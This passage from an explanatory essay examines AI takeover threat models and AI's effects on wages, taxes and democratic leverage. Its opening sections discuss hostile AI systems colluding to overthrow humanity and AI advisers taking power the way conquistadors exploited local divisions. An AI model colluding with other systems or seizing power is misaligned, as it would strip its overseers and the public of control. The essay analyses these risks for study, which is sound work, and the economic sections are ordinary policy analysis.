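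Tom Davidson, who took part in the discussion, thought a six-month lag was unimportant because factories and armies take years to build. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, that slower AI progress would leave more time for defence, and that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous. They mainly disagree about who would control the second-strongest AI and whether it would be safe. If Kokotajlo is right about that, better filters and software would not be enough.

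Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, thought several strong but hostile AI systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since a single defector could expose the others and people could offer it rewards backed by law. AI systems planning a coup could rely only on promises from other lawbreakers. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a large enough offer, even if such an offer would work. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't check whether a superintelligence would keep its side of a bargain.

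The number of rival companies may also be a poor guide to how much protection they offer. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the companies train their systems with similar methods and data. Suppose five companies each have a 30 per cent chance of producing a hostile system. If the risks were independent, all five systems would be hostile about once in 400 cases. If the risk came entirely from a mistake they all shared, all five would be hostile 30 per cent of the time. The balance of power is therefore a stronger objection if companies use different methods, and if outsiders can find out whether the resulting systems differ in ways that affect this risk.

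### What the conquistadors' victories show

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes three cases in which a small force defeated much larger populations. One is Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The two armies may have been about equal in size, and Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of their own side. They led the coalition and later betrayed their allies, but they could not have taken the city alone.

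Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532. An epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war. Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, at a meeting, issued orders through him for several months and then killed him. He then took Cuzco, the Inca capital, with local allies who included some Inca generals. Spain took another 40 years to gain full control, and during one revolt the Incas destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

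Kokotajlo's other example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted to control trade rather than rule whole empires. Even so, he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea.

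Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, attributes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to both technology and skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests. The historian Matthew Restall also rejects the idea that a few exceptional men explain the Spanish victories. He stresses disease, native allies and steel weapons, and shows that Cortés followed methods other Spaniards had already used, such as capturing local rulers.

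Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike, so the sources need to be read with caution. Stories in which cunning Spaniards outwit naive locals may partly reflect this bias.

The lesson of Cortés's conquest depends heavily on how much disease contributed to it. Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought disease was the main cause. He replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital. Even if an epidemic had killed nine-tenths of the population, the Spaniards would still have been heavily outnumbered. But an epidemic also kills rulers and commanders, so the surviving tenth may have much less than a tenth of the society's former strength. A small force that defeats a society weakened in this way might lose to a healthy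 one.

The East India Company's victory at Plassey, in Bengal, in 1757 owed more to divisions among its opponents than to disease. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against about 50,000 under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. One of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides and kept his troops out of the fighting. The company made him nawab and later used Bengal's taxes to pay for a much larger army, most of which was also Indian.

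Like Cortés, the company used local divisions to gain control of people and resources it had lacked at the start. Kokotajlo suggests AI could take a similar course, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge. This is more plausible than a war between humans and robots, because the AI systems wouldn't need their own army at the beginning. They would also know far more about human society than Cortés knew about Mexico.

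In other ways, AI systems would start from a weaker position than the conquerors did. The conquerors had bodies, so they could seize food, weapons and hostages, and ships brought them reinforcements. AI systems depend on chips and electricity that people own, and people can test and retrain them before giving them any power. But the outcome could be worse if people lost. The Spaniards had a reason to keep the conquered population alive because they needed workers. As a reader of Karnofsky's essay noted, AI systems with enough robots might have no economic use for people.

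Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their outcome. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region and period are too many for coincidence, and that before he had heard of Albuquerque, he predicted he would find a third. But he was looking for another success, and estimating how often small forces win also requires counting the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

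In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with only a limited advantage. The cases support this if we count the allies the force gathers along the way as part of it. They are good evidence against assuming that eight billion people must win simply because of their numbers, but they don't show how likely AI systems would be to succeed.

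### The comparison with other primates

Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, which are far stronger than humans but now depend more on human decisions than on their own for survival. The comparison shows that physical strength gives a species little protection against another that can plan, invent and teach. It fits the version of the claim based on ability better than the conquests do, because Spaniards and Aztecs were equally intelligent.

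Human dominance over other great apes is weaker evidence that a few minds could defeat many. One unarmed person in a forest would have little chance against a group of hostile chimpanzees. Human power comes from language, knowledge built up over thousands of generations, and cooperation among large numbers of people. Humans also far outnumber the other great apes today. A large population of AI copies that shared what they learned would resemble human society more closely than a single superintelligent machine, so the comparison also supports the version of the claim in which AI systems prevail through numbers.

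Unlike gorillas, which had no part in designing humans, people choose how to train AI systems, can study them before use and can build others to help with defence. These advantages help little if people can't tell what a system is trying to do, or if they come to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. The great apes also lost much of their territory without a war, because people who hardly ever wanted to defeat them cleared the forests for farmland and timber.

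## Working out what happens to human wages and work

Like the great apes, people could be outcompeted without a fight if AI took over most paid work. Economists often respond that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people would still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything, because AI couldn't do everything at once. The principle is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about wages than it seems to.

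### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make one unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only one. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in making B. If the number of AI hours is fixed, the person should make B. Each unit they make frees a tenth of an AI hour, which is enough to make 10 more units of A, so an employer could pay the person up to 10 units of A an hour, compared with the one unit they could make alone.

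Now suppose that anyone can always buy another AI hour for $2. That hour yields 10 units of B, so B costs at most $0.20 a unit, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour's work, or $400 for a 2,000-hour year. Comparative advantage still holds, because A now costs two cents a unit and $0.20 still buys 10 units of it. But the person also has to pay for food and rent, which may not have become cheaper.

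The person's hour is worth a tenth of an AI hour in both cases. If chips were so scarce that an AI hour cost $200, the person could earn $20 an hour. The reassurance therefore depends on AI labour staying scarce, but the price of AI labour has been falling steeply, according to Epoch AI's data.

A larger version of the example shows why wages and the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for work) can move in opposite directions. Suppose consumers want bundles of ten A and one B, and people supply 1,000 hours of work. A person needs 11 hours to make a bundle, and an AI needs 0.2 hours.

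| AI hours available | Bundles produced | Pay per human hour, in bundles | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 0.09 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5,500 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50,500 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,500 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

Pay rises to 5.5 times its original level and then stops rising, however many AI hours there are. Nearly all the further growth goes to the owners of the AI.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

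Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, proves a general version of this result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and literature. Growth would stall if the supply of bottleneck work stopped growing, but it could continue with a fixed supply of supplementary work.

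As compute grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. If AI specialised in what it does best and left the rest to people, its products would pile up while everything that people made stayed scarce. A large enough AI workforce therefore does both kinds of work, just as it makes both goods in the table.

In Restrepo's model, workers earn the price of a unit of compute multiplied by the number of units needed to replace them. Firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans, but it pays less than the cost of the compute that could do it, because otherwise firms would automate it. Wages stay positive, while labour's share of income tends to zero.

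He argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before any automation. A group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the economy is efficient, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much as they would in the zone.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's workers would be starting from a world where machines already do much of the work, not from one without automation. This raises the pay of people whose skills machines can't yet replace, and those people could lose a great deal when the last of their tasks is automated. *Discussion* also cites evidence that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

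It is also hard to tell from Restrepo's result when the labour share would fall. He compares the computing power of human brains with that of machines, and estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Five billion people of working age would together perform between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁷. The 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could perform about 1.5 × 10²². If AGI existed, the upper limit on the labour share would fall to a half once machines matched the human total, which would take between 6 and 14 years at the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year. The labour share could fall sooner, because brain compute is a poor measure of what a job requires, or later, if chips or power were in short supply.

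### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the path to full automation. They break work into very small tasks, such as grading a problem set or reading a student's facial expression, and rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs for each. Every year machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so when machines make some of them cheap, the others become more valuable.

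Automation raises wages by making the economy richer, but it also lowers them by crowding people into the tasks that are left. Investment in new machines raises wages again, because more machines increase the demand for people to do the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise by about 2% a year |
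| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail that machines never do | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the paper's parameters, wages in the collapse fall to about 64 per cent below their starting level. People would earn exactly that wage in the model if there were no machines. Korinek and Suh's collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's guarantee, because Restrepo measures from an economy without AI, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do 61 per cent of the tasks.

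The same amount of automation can raise or lower wages, depending on how many machines have been built. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks. If investors have had time to build all the machines worth building, wages in the model are almost ten times their starting level, because the remaining tenth of the work limits total output. If the stock of machines hasn't grown, wages are at their lowest. When some tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse permanently.

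If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. These forecasts therefore depend on whether any important work will remain for people, and how fast companies can build the equipment that makes that work valuable. The simulations use standard values for quantities such as saving and depreciation, but nobody has measured how complex the tasks in a real economy are.

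### Why wages keep falling in Hanson's model

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) reaches a gloomier conclusion with a simpler model. Output depends on labour, computers and other capital, and the price of computers halves every two years. At first, machines that can replace a person are too expensive to build, so people do all the work that requires intelligence and their wages rise with output. Once the machines are cheap enough, a person can't charge more than a machine that does the same job. Wages then halve every two years along with the price of computers, and after ten years are 3 per cent of their previous level. Meanwhile, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year.

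Wages level off in Restrepo's model but not in Hanson's, because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to scale. Doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. He makes this assumption to keep growth steady, but it has the same effect as a fixed supply of something that production needs, such as land.

Hanson's result reverses if people keep spending 5 per cent of total income on services that only humans can provide. Wages then rise by about 30 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Even if wages had first dropped by four-fifths, they would recover in about five and a half years. The calculation assumes that the share stays at 5 per cent as machines get better at everything else.

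### How automation could shrink the economy

In the models so far, total output rises even when wages collapse. But *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes an economy in which everyone eventually becomes poorer. Each generation works when young, lives on its savings when old and leaves nothing to its children. Young people either write software or do work that needs no software. The economists call the second group priests, as Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*

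A breakthrough then makes software last longer. Programmers' pay rises, some priests retrain as programmers, and the economy booms. But the old software keeps running, so the next generation of programmers competes with the work of people who have retired or died. Their wages fall, so they save less. Young people's savings fund the economy's machines and buildings, so the stock of both shrinks, and output may eventually shrink too.

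In one simulation in the journal version of October 2026, income rises by 7.8 per cent and later falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. Wages end up almost 25 per cent lower. Kotlikoff wrote earlier that one journal after another had rejected the paper as too conjectural.

The decline happens only if nobody replaces the lost savings. Kotlikoff defends this assumption by arguing that older generations in rich countries care little about what they leave behind, citing the public debts they pass on. But wealthy families leave large estates, and companies reinvest their profits. If the owners of AI saved most of what they earned, capital could grow while wages fell, and total output would not have to shrink.

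In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, distinguishes this loss of capital from a collapse in demand. Demand could collapse if most people had no money to buy what machines produced, and the few with money already had all they wanted. Firms would then cut production and investment. The second condition is hard to meet, because a rich owner who has enough cars and houses can still spend money on data centres, rockets or medical research.

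### When pay could fall below the cost of living

Low wages do less harm if prices fall with them. A person who earns $0.20 an hour could live on it if robots made food and housing almost free. Pay can fall below the cost of living only if AI competes with people for something that they need to live and that neither can make more of.

Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model. They call it M, for minerals or matter, but it could equally be land or sunlight. Once machines can do everything, wages follow this formula:

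wage ∝ (M ÷ (K + L))^(1 − α)

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of people, and 1 − α is the share of income that goes to the owners of M. If that share is 10 per cent and the combined number of machines and workers grows a thousandfold, wages fall by half and the rent for a unit of land rises about 500 times. A day's pay then rents a thousandth as much land as before.

The owner of a field, for example, could rent it to a farmer or to a company that would cover it with solar panels to power AI workers. If those AI workers earn more than the people the field would feed, the company can outbid the farmer. Restrepo's zone without AI would not protect workers from this, because they would still need land and energy and would have to pay the same price for them as everyone else.

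Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when such resources are scarce, but he thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help a family that owned a farm but not a tenant, so the outcome would depend heavily on ownership and redistribution.

This danger is probably further away than a fall in wages. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be the main shortages at first, and companies can build more of both. Agriculture also uses far more land than data centres. AI could raise rents or electricity prices in particular places much sooner, but that would be much less serious than people being unable to afford food anywhere.

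### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines replaced. According to Kotlikoff, the number of horses has fallen from 25 million a century ago to fewer than 7 million today, and almost none of those still work. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something after the petrol engine arrived, but they lost their jobs because at most tasks their work no longer paid for their feed and stabling.

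The history of horses also shows that demand can rise before it collapses. Hanson notes that technology first complemented horses, as carriages did, and later replaced them. In the United States, the number of horses kept growing for decades after the first railways, because horses still had to carry goods to and from the station. Demand for horses in 1900 showed no sign of the coming collapse.

But a horse mainly supplied muscle power, so a single invention could replace most of what it did. A person who loses one kind of work can learn another, so AI would have to match people at nearly everything before they ran out of other work. Unlike horses, people are also the economy's customers, own land, shares and houses, and decide how many children to have. These differences make it less likely that people would go hungry after losing their jobs. But property and political rights do not make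 anyone's labour more valuable, so the comparison with horses is still a good reason to worry about wages.

Many of the remaining horses are kept for riding and racing, which cars can't replace. People might likewise keep the jobs where customers want a human.

### Work that people want other people to do

In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes to Dwarkesh Patel a "relational sector" of jobs in which a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. Human involvement stays scarce as machines make other things abundant. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is the reason people watch. People would still have a reason to watch the Olympic 100 metres final even if a robot could run the distance in five seconds.

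A society could also reserve jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even where machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible.

Restrepo doubts that most people would insist on a human over, for example, an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and has the skills of the best practitioners in the world. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This argument applies less to performing and competing than to medicine or therapy, where patients mainly want to get well.

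The size of the relational sector matters as much as its survival. If the labour share fell from 60 to 5 per cent, total output would have to grow twelvefold just to keep total wages where they were. At 15 per cent annual growth, this would take about 18 years. Wages might eventually be higher than today, but many workers would wait a long time for that. Most of them would have to work as performers, carers or companions for the people who owned the machines.

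### Bottlenecks and new tasks

People may also keep their jobs because machines still can't do some essential part of the work. Aghion and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes the same point about "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to do the parts of their jobs that computers can't.

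Bottlenecks tend to raise the pay of whoever can relieve them. If AI designed buildings in minutes, electricians and bricklayers would be in greater demand. Denain and Rivière's forecast of robot production suggests that many manual workers could be in this position for years. An accountant in her fifties who can't easily become an electrician would benefit less, and if a million accountants did retrain as electricians, electricians' pay would fall.

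High costs can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already perform. It found that human labour would stay cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Prices on Epoch AI's benchmarks have been falling far faster than that, but they exclude the cost of fitting a system into a particular factory or office, which could fall much more slowly.

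In the past, automation has also created new kinds of work. In a 2018 model, Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu assumed that only humans could develop new tasks, which kept people in demand as machines took over the old ones. Kotlikoff objects that AI now invents products and writes code, and that few people ever invented new tasks. Korinek and Suh add that most new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what the output should be, types a request, reads the result and tries again. A machine that could do each of these things could do the job without anyone having to automate it separately.

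In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan expects jobs to change radically without disappearing. He speculates that if AI makes large programs cheap and reliable, companies may stop buying standard software and have it built for each team instead. That would create a lot of work in deciding what each team needs. Whether people would do that work depends on how good AI agents become at judgement, which is still one of their weaker abilities.

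New work helps only the people who can move into it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of an automating economy, covers two extremes: workers whose tasks are automated either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The real outcome must fall somewhere between, depending on how fast the change happens. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation back. If good algorithms are scarce instead, he expects pay to drop suddenly whenever a new method arrives, because firms will already have the chips to use it.

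### Early evidence from jobs and firms

In nearly all of these models, wages can hold up while AI does a small part of the work. In Hanson's model, wages rise until machines are cheap enough to replace workers. Wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario grow before they collapse, and the economy in *Robots Are Us* booms before it shrinks. Good labour-market news in 2026 is therefore consistent with both the hopeful and the gloomy models.

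*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three paths for the United States up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total wages could still rise, because the economy would need to grow by only a third to make up for labour's smaller share.

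The economists also asked American adults what they expected. The median answers matched the middle scenario, in which GDP is 8 per cent higher by 2030 because of AI and cognitive employment is 4 per cent lower. These expectations may be too high or too low.

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of the same age in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. The study found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Employers adjusted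 mostly through hiring and employment, and pay changed little.

In their August 2026 update, the gap had reached 19 per cent, but the update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The gap does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people are out of work, because some may have found jobs in other occupations and part of the gap could come from faster hiring elsewhere.

Remote work might explain some of the decline. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly done at a screen, so they are among the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Controlling for firm-wide changes does not remove this effect, because it falls on the firm's youngest workers. Comparing exposed jobs at firms that require staff to work on site with the same jobs at firms that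 don't would help separate the two causes.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the data would fit several models. Firms might have automated the simple tasks they used to give beginners, making experienced workers more valuable, as in Korinek and Suh's model when machines do only part of the work. Or beginners might be the first group to face competition that will later reach everyone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether older workers' pay starts to follow the falling price of AI labour.

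Most American firms had not adopted AI by the middle of 2026. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to results from the same Census Bureau survey question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50 per cent. The survey question doesn't distinguish a firm that occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has handed its customer service to AI agents, so the amount of work AI does could rise fast even if adoption rises slowly.

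If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually quickly. American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026. But in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, and that measure grew by only 0.07 per cent. This is good evidence against large-scale replacement up to March 2026, though AI agents have become considerably more capable since then.

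## Testing whether economic loss becomes political loss

Even if AI took over most paid work, people could vote for a government that taxed the machines and shared out the proceeds. Most hopeful accounts of a world without jobs depend on this, so they assume that voters would keep their influence after their work had lost its value. Several writers doubt that they would.

### Why governments need their citizens

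States need money, officials and armed force, and most have had to get all three from the people they govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need gives citizens leverage apart from elections. Most people pay taxes and obey the law without being forced to, and a government could not function for long without this cooperation. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of more responsive states to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. AI could earn the money, staff the offices and do the fighting. Citizens would then have less to withhold, even if they still voted.

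The loss would matter most in the army and the police. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how much harm a government can do to the population they come from. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obeyed every order would have removed that obstacle. Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to insist on this beforehand and check that it worked.

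AI inspectors and clerks could work faster and more consistently than the officials they replaced and, if the government controlled them, would not take bribes or build up private followings. But human officials use judgement when they apply a rule, and the public can question them. If politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, an election might replace the politicians without changing much else. Governments might also feel they had to automate too, because a rival state that automated its army and ministries would gain an advantage.

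A state that needed its citizens less would not necessarily stop being a democracy. Elections also rest on courts, habits, and parties that expect to need fair rules when they are out of power, none of which depends directly on the price of labour. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major pressure on governments to serve their people, but expects existing democracies to continue at least for a while. On that view, people would lose a safeguard when their wages fell, but might not notice until a government tried to act against their interests.

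### How much tax comes from work

Taxes are the easiest part of this dependence to measure. OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) covers the organisation's 38 members, most of them rich democracies. It gives these shares of total tax revenue for 2023:

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Both together | Corporate income tax | Taxes on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
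| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 49.2% | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 63.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 64.8% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| Norway | 23.0% | 22.2% | 45.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |
| Chile | 9.3% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 25.3% | 54.2% |

Roughly half of the average country's revenue therefore comes from taxes that fall mainly on work. The share could be lower because personal income tax also falls on investments, self-employment and pensions, which a companion chapter by the OECD (2025) tries to separate out, or higher because people pay much of their consumption tax out of wages. Dependence on work was still growing in 2024, when social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries and governments raised effective tax rates on labour, according to the OECD (2025).

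In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of American income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If all of the 63.5 per cent came from work, tax rates stayed the same and other taxes kept pace with the economy, total revenue would fall by about 16 per cent relative to GDP. The government could fill that gap by taxing profits or spending. It could not go on filling it by raising taxes on wages. A formula by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, gives the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

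maximum = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

Here L is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, and 4.9 per cent when it is 5 per cent. OECD governments collected 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, so at the lower labour share they would have to raise about six-sevenths of that revenue from other sources.

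Chile is a democracy that raises only 15 per cent of its tax revenue from income tax and social contributions, so a government can evidently answer to voters without taxing their wages heavily. But Chileans still fund the state through taxes on consumption, which provide more than half of its revenue.

### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its people. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position. In an earlier essay, Drago wrote that AGI looks more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because only immensely wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. Drago and Laine argue that once AI produces the income, states and companies no longer profit from educating people, employing them or keeping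 them content. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists and political scientists have studied in oil-rich countries.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the political side of the resource curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He found a similar effect for exports of other minerals, but not for other commodities. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces, and that growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education and new kinds of work, that help people organise.

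Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons confuse cause and effect. Bad government may keep a country from developing other industries and leave it dependent on oil. They followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and looked for a loss of democracy as resource income grew. They found none, and some of their results suggested that democracy increased. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that.

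Together, these studies give fair support to the idea that oil money helps dictators stay in power, but much less to the idea that it destroys democracies. Venezuela depended heavily on oil while holding competitive elections for four decades from 1958, and its democracy broke down only later.

Norway, the usual counterexample, was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but it has never stopped depending on taxes from its people. Personal income tax and social contributions bring in about 19 per cent of its GDP, slightly more than the OECD average of 17 per cent. Norway also collects high corporate tax revenue, much of it from oil companies. Its history therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall while its citizens continue to work and pay taxes, but not what would happen if they had nothing left to tax.

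The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one way. Oil pays for an army and a civil service, but people still have to staff them, and AI could remove that need too. In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Many oil states had no strong democratic institutions when oil revenue began, while countries such as Germany would face AI with established courts, parties and newspapers. Oil revenue also tends to go directly to the government that owns the oilfield, whereas AI profits would go first to private companies, mostly American ones. A country without such companies could lose its wage taxes and gain no windfall. Its government would then be short of money and would still need whatever its citizens could contribute.

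Drago and Laine don't think the curse is inevitable. They want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, and they want stronger democratic institutions. They recognise that spreading powerful technology widely would also help people who want to cause havoc, which would give governments a reason to centralise it again. It will also be harder to invent anything that keeps human work valuable as AI gets better.

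### Taxing AI

Many economists would reply that governments can tax the AI instead. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on the tokens that an AI model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government would collect 10 cents on a $1 bill. The tax would go to the country where the customer lives, so Greece or Argentina could tax the AI its people use even if the model ran abroad. A higher corporate tax, by contrast, might lead companies to move their data centres abroad.

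AI companies could under-report their tokens, because only they can see how a model produced its answer. Cloud companies, which often run the models, would therefore keep independent token counts. If those counts were inconclusive, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model, a method Irwin and colleagues borrow from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers. Neither the independent counts nor the standard rates method works reliably yet. A firm that ran an open model on its own chips could avoid the tax unless governments tracked the chips.

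One flaw in the proposal is that it exempts businesses that use AI to produce something else, so as not to discourage investment. Such exemptions are normal for a consumption tax, but this one means that a firm could replace its accountants with AI agents and pay no token tax on them. It leaves in place much of the bias that Irwin and colleagues set out to correct, in which the tax system taxes a worker more than a machine that does the same job.

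They also prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, because a FLOP tax would be lower when a more efficient model did the same work. But a tax set as a percentage of the bill also shrinks as AI gets cheaper. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

At first the tax would also raise little. If the leading developers' revenue reached $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, as Li and Bye's projection suggests, a 10 per cent tax on all of it would raise $100 billion worldwide, compared with the more than $7 trillion that federal, state and local governments collect in the United States alone. Smaller countries might not dare to impose the tax, since the United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

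Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead, to an economy in which autonomous AI systems would have to pay tax themselves. They compare setting the tax rate to deciding how much to harvest. Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 20 per cent a year. A government that takes all the growth gets 20 every year. If it takes only 5 per cent of the capital each year, the capital grows to about 405 in ten years, when the tax brings in about 20 a year and revenue is still rising. The right rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present. The calculation assumes that humans can still make the AI systems pay.

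Even a tax that worked perfectly would not solve the political problem. The more a government relied on AI for its revenue, the more it would resemble a rentier state. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who depended on the state for their income would have lost their economic leverage over it, and the state would have gained leverage over them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so, but later governments would still have to choose to spend the revenue on their citizens.

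### Giving people the capital

Distributing the machines might give people more secure control than distributing the income from them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital, leaving aside how the state would raise the money.

| Proposal | What people get | How they could influence the firms |
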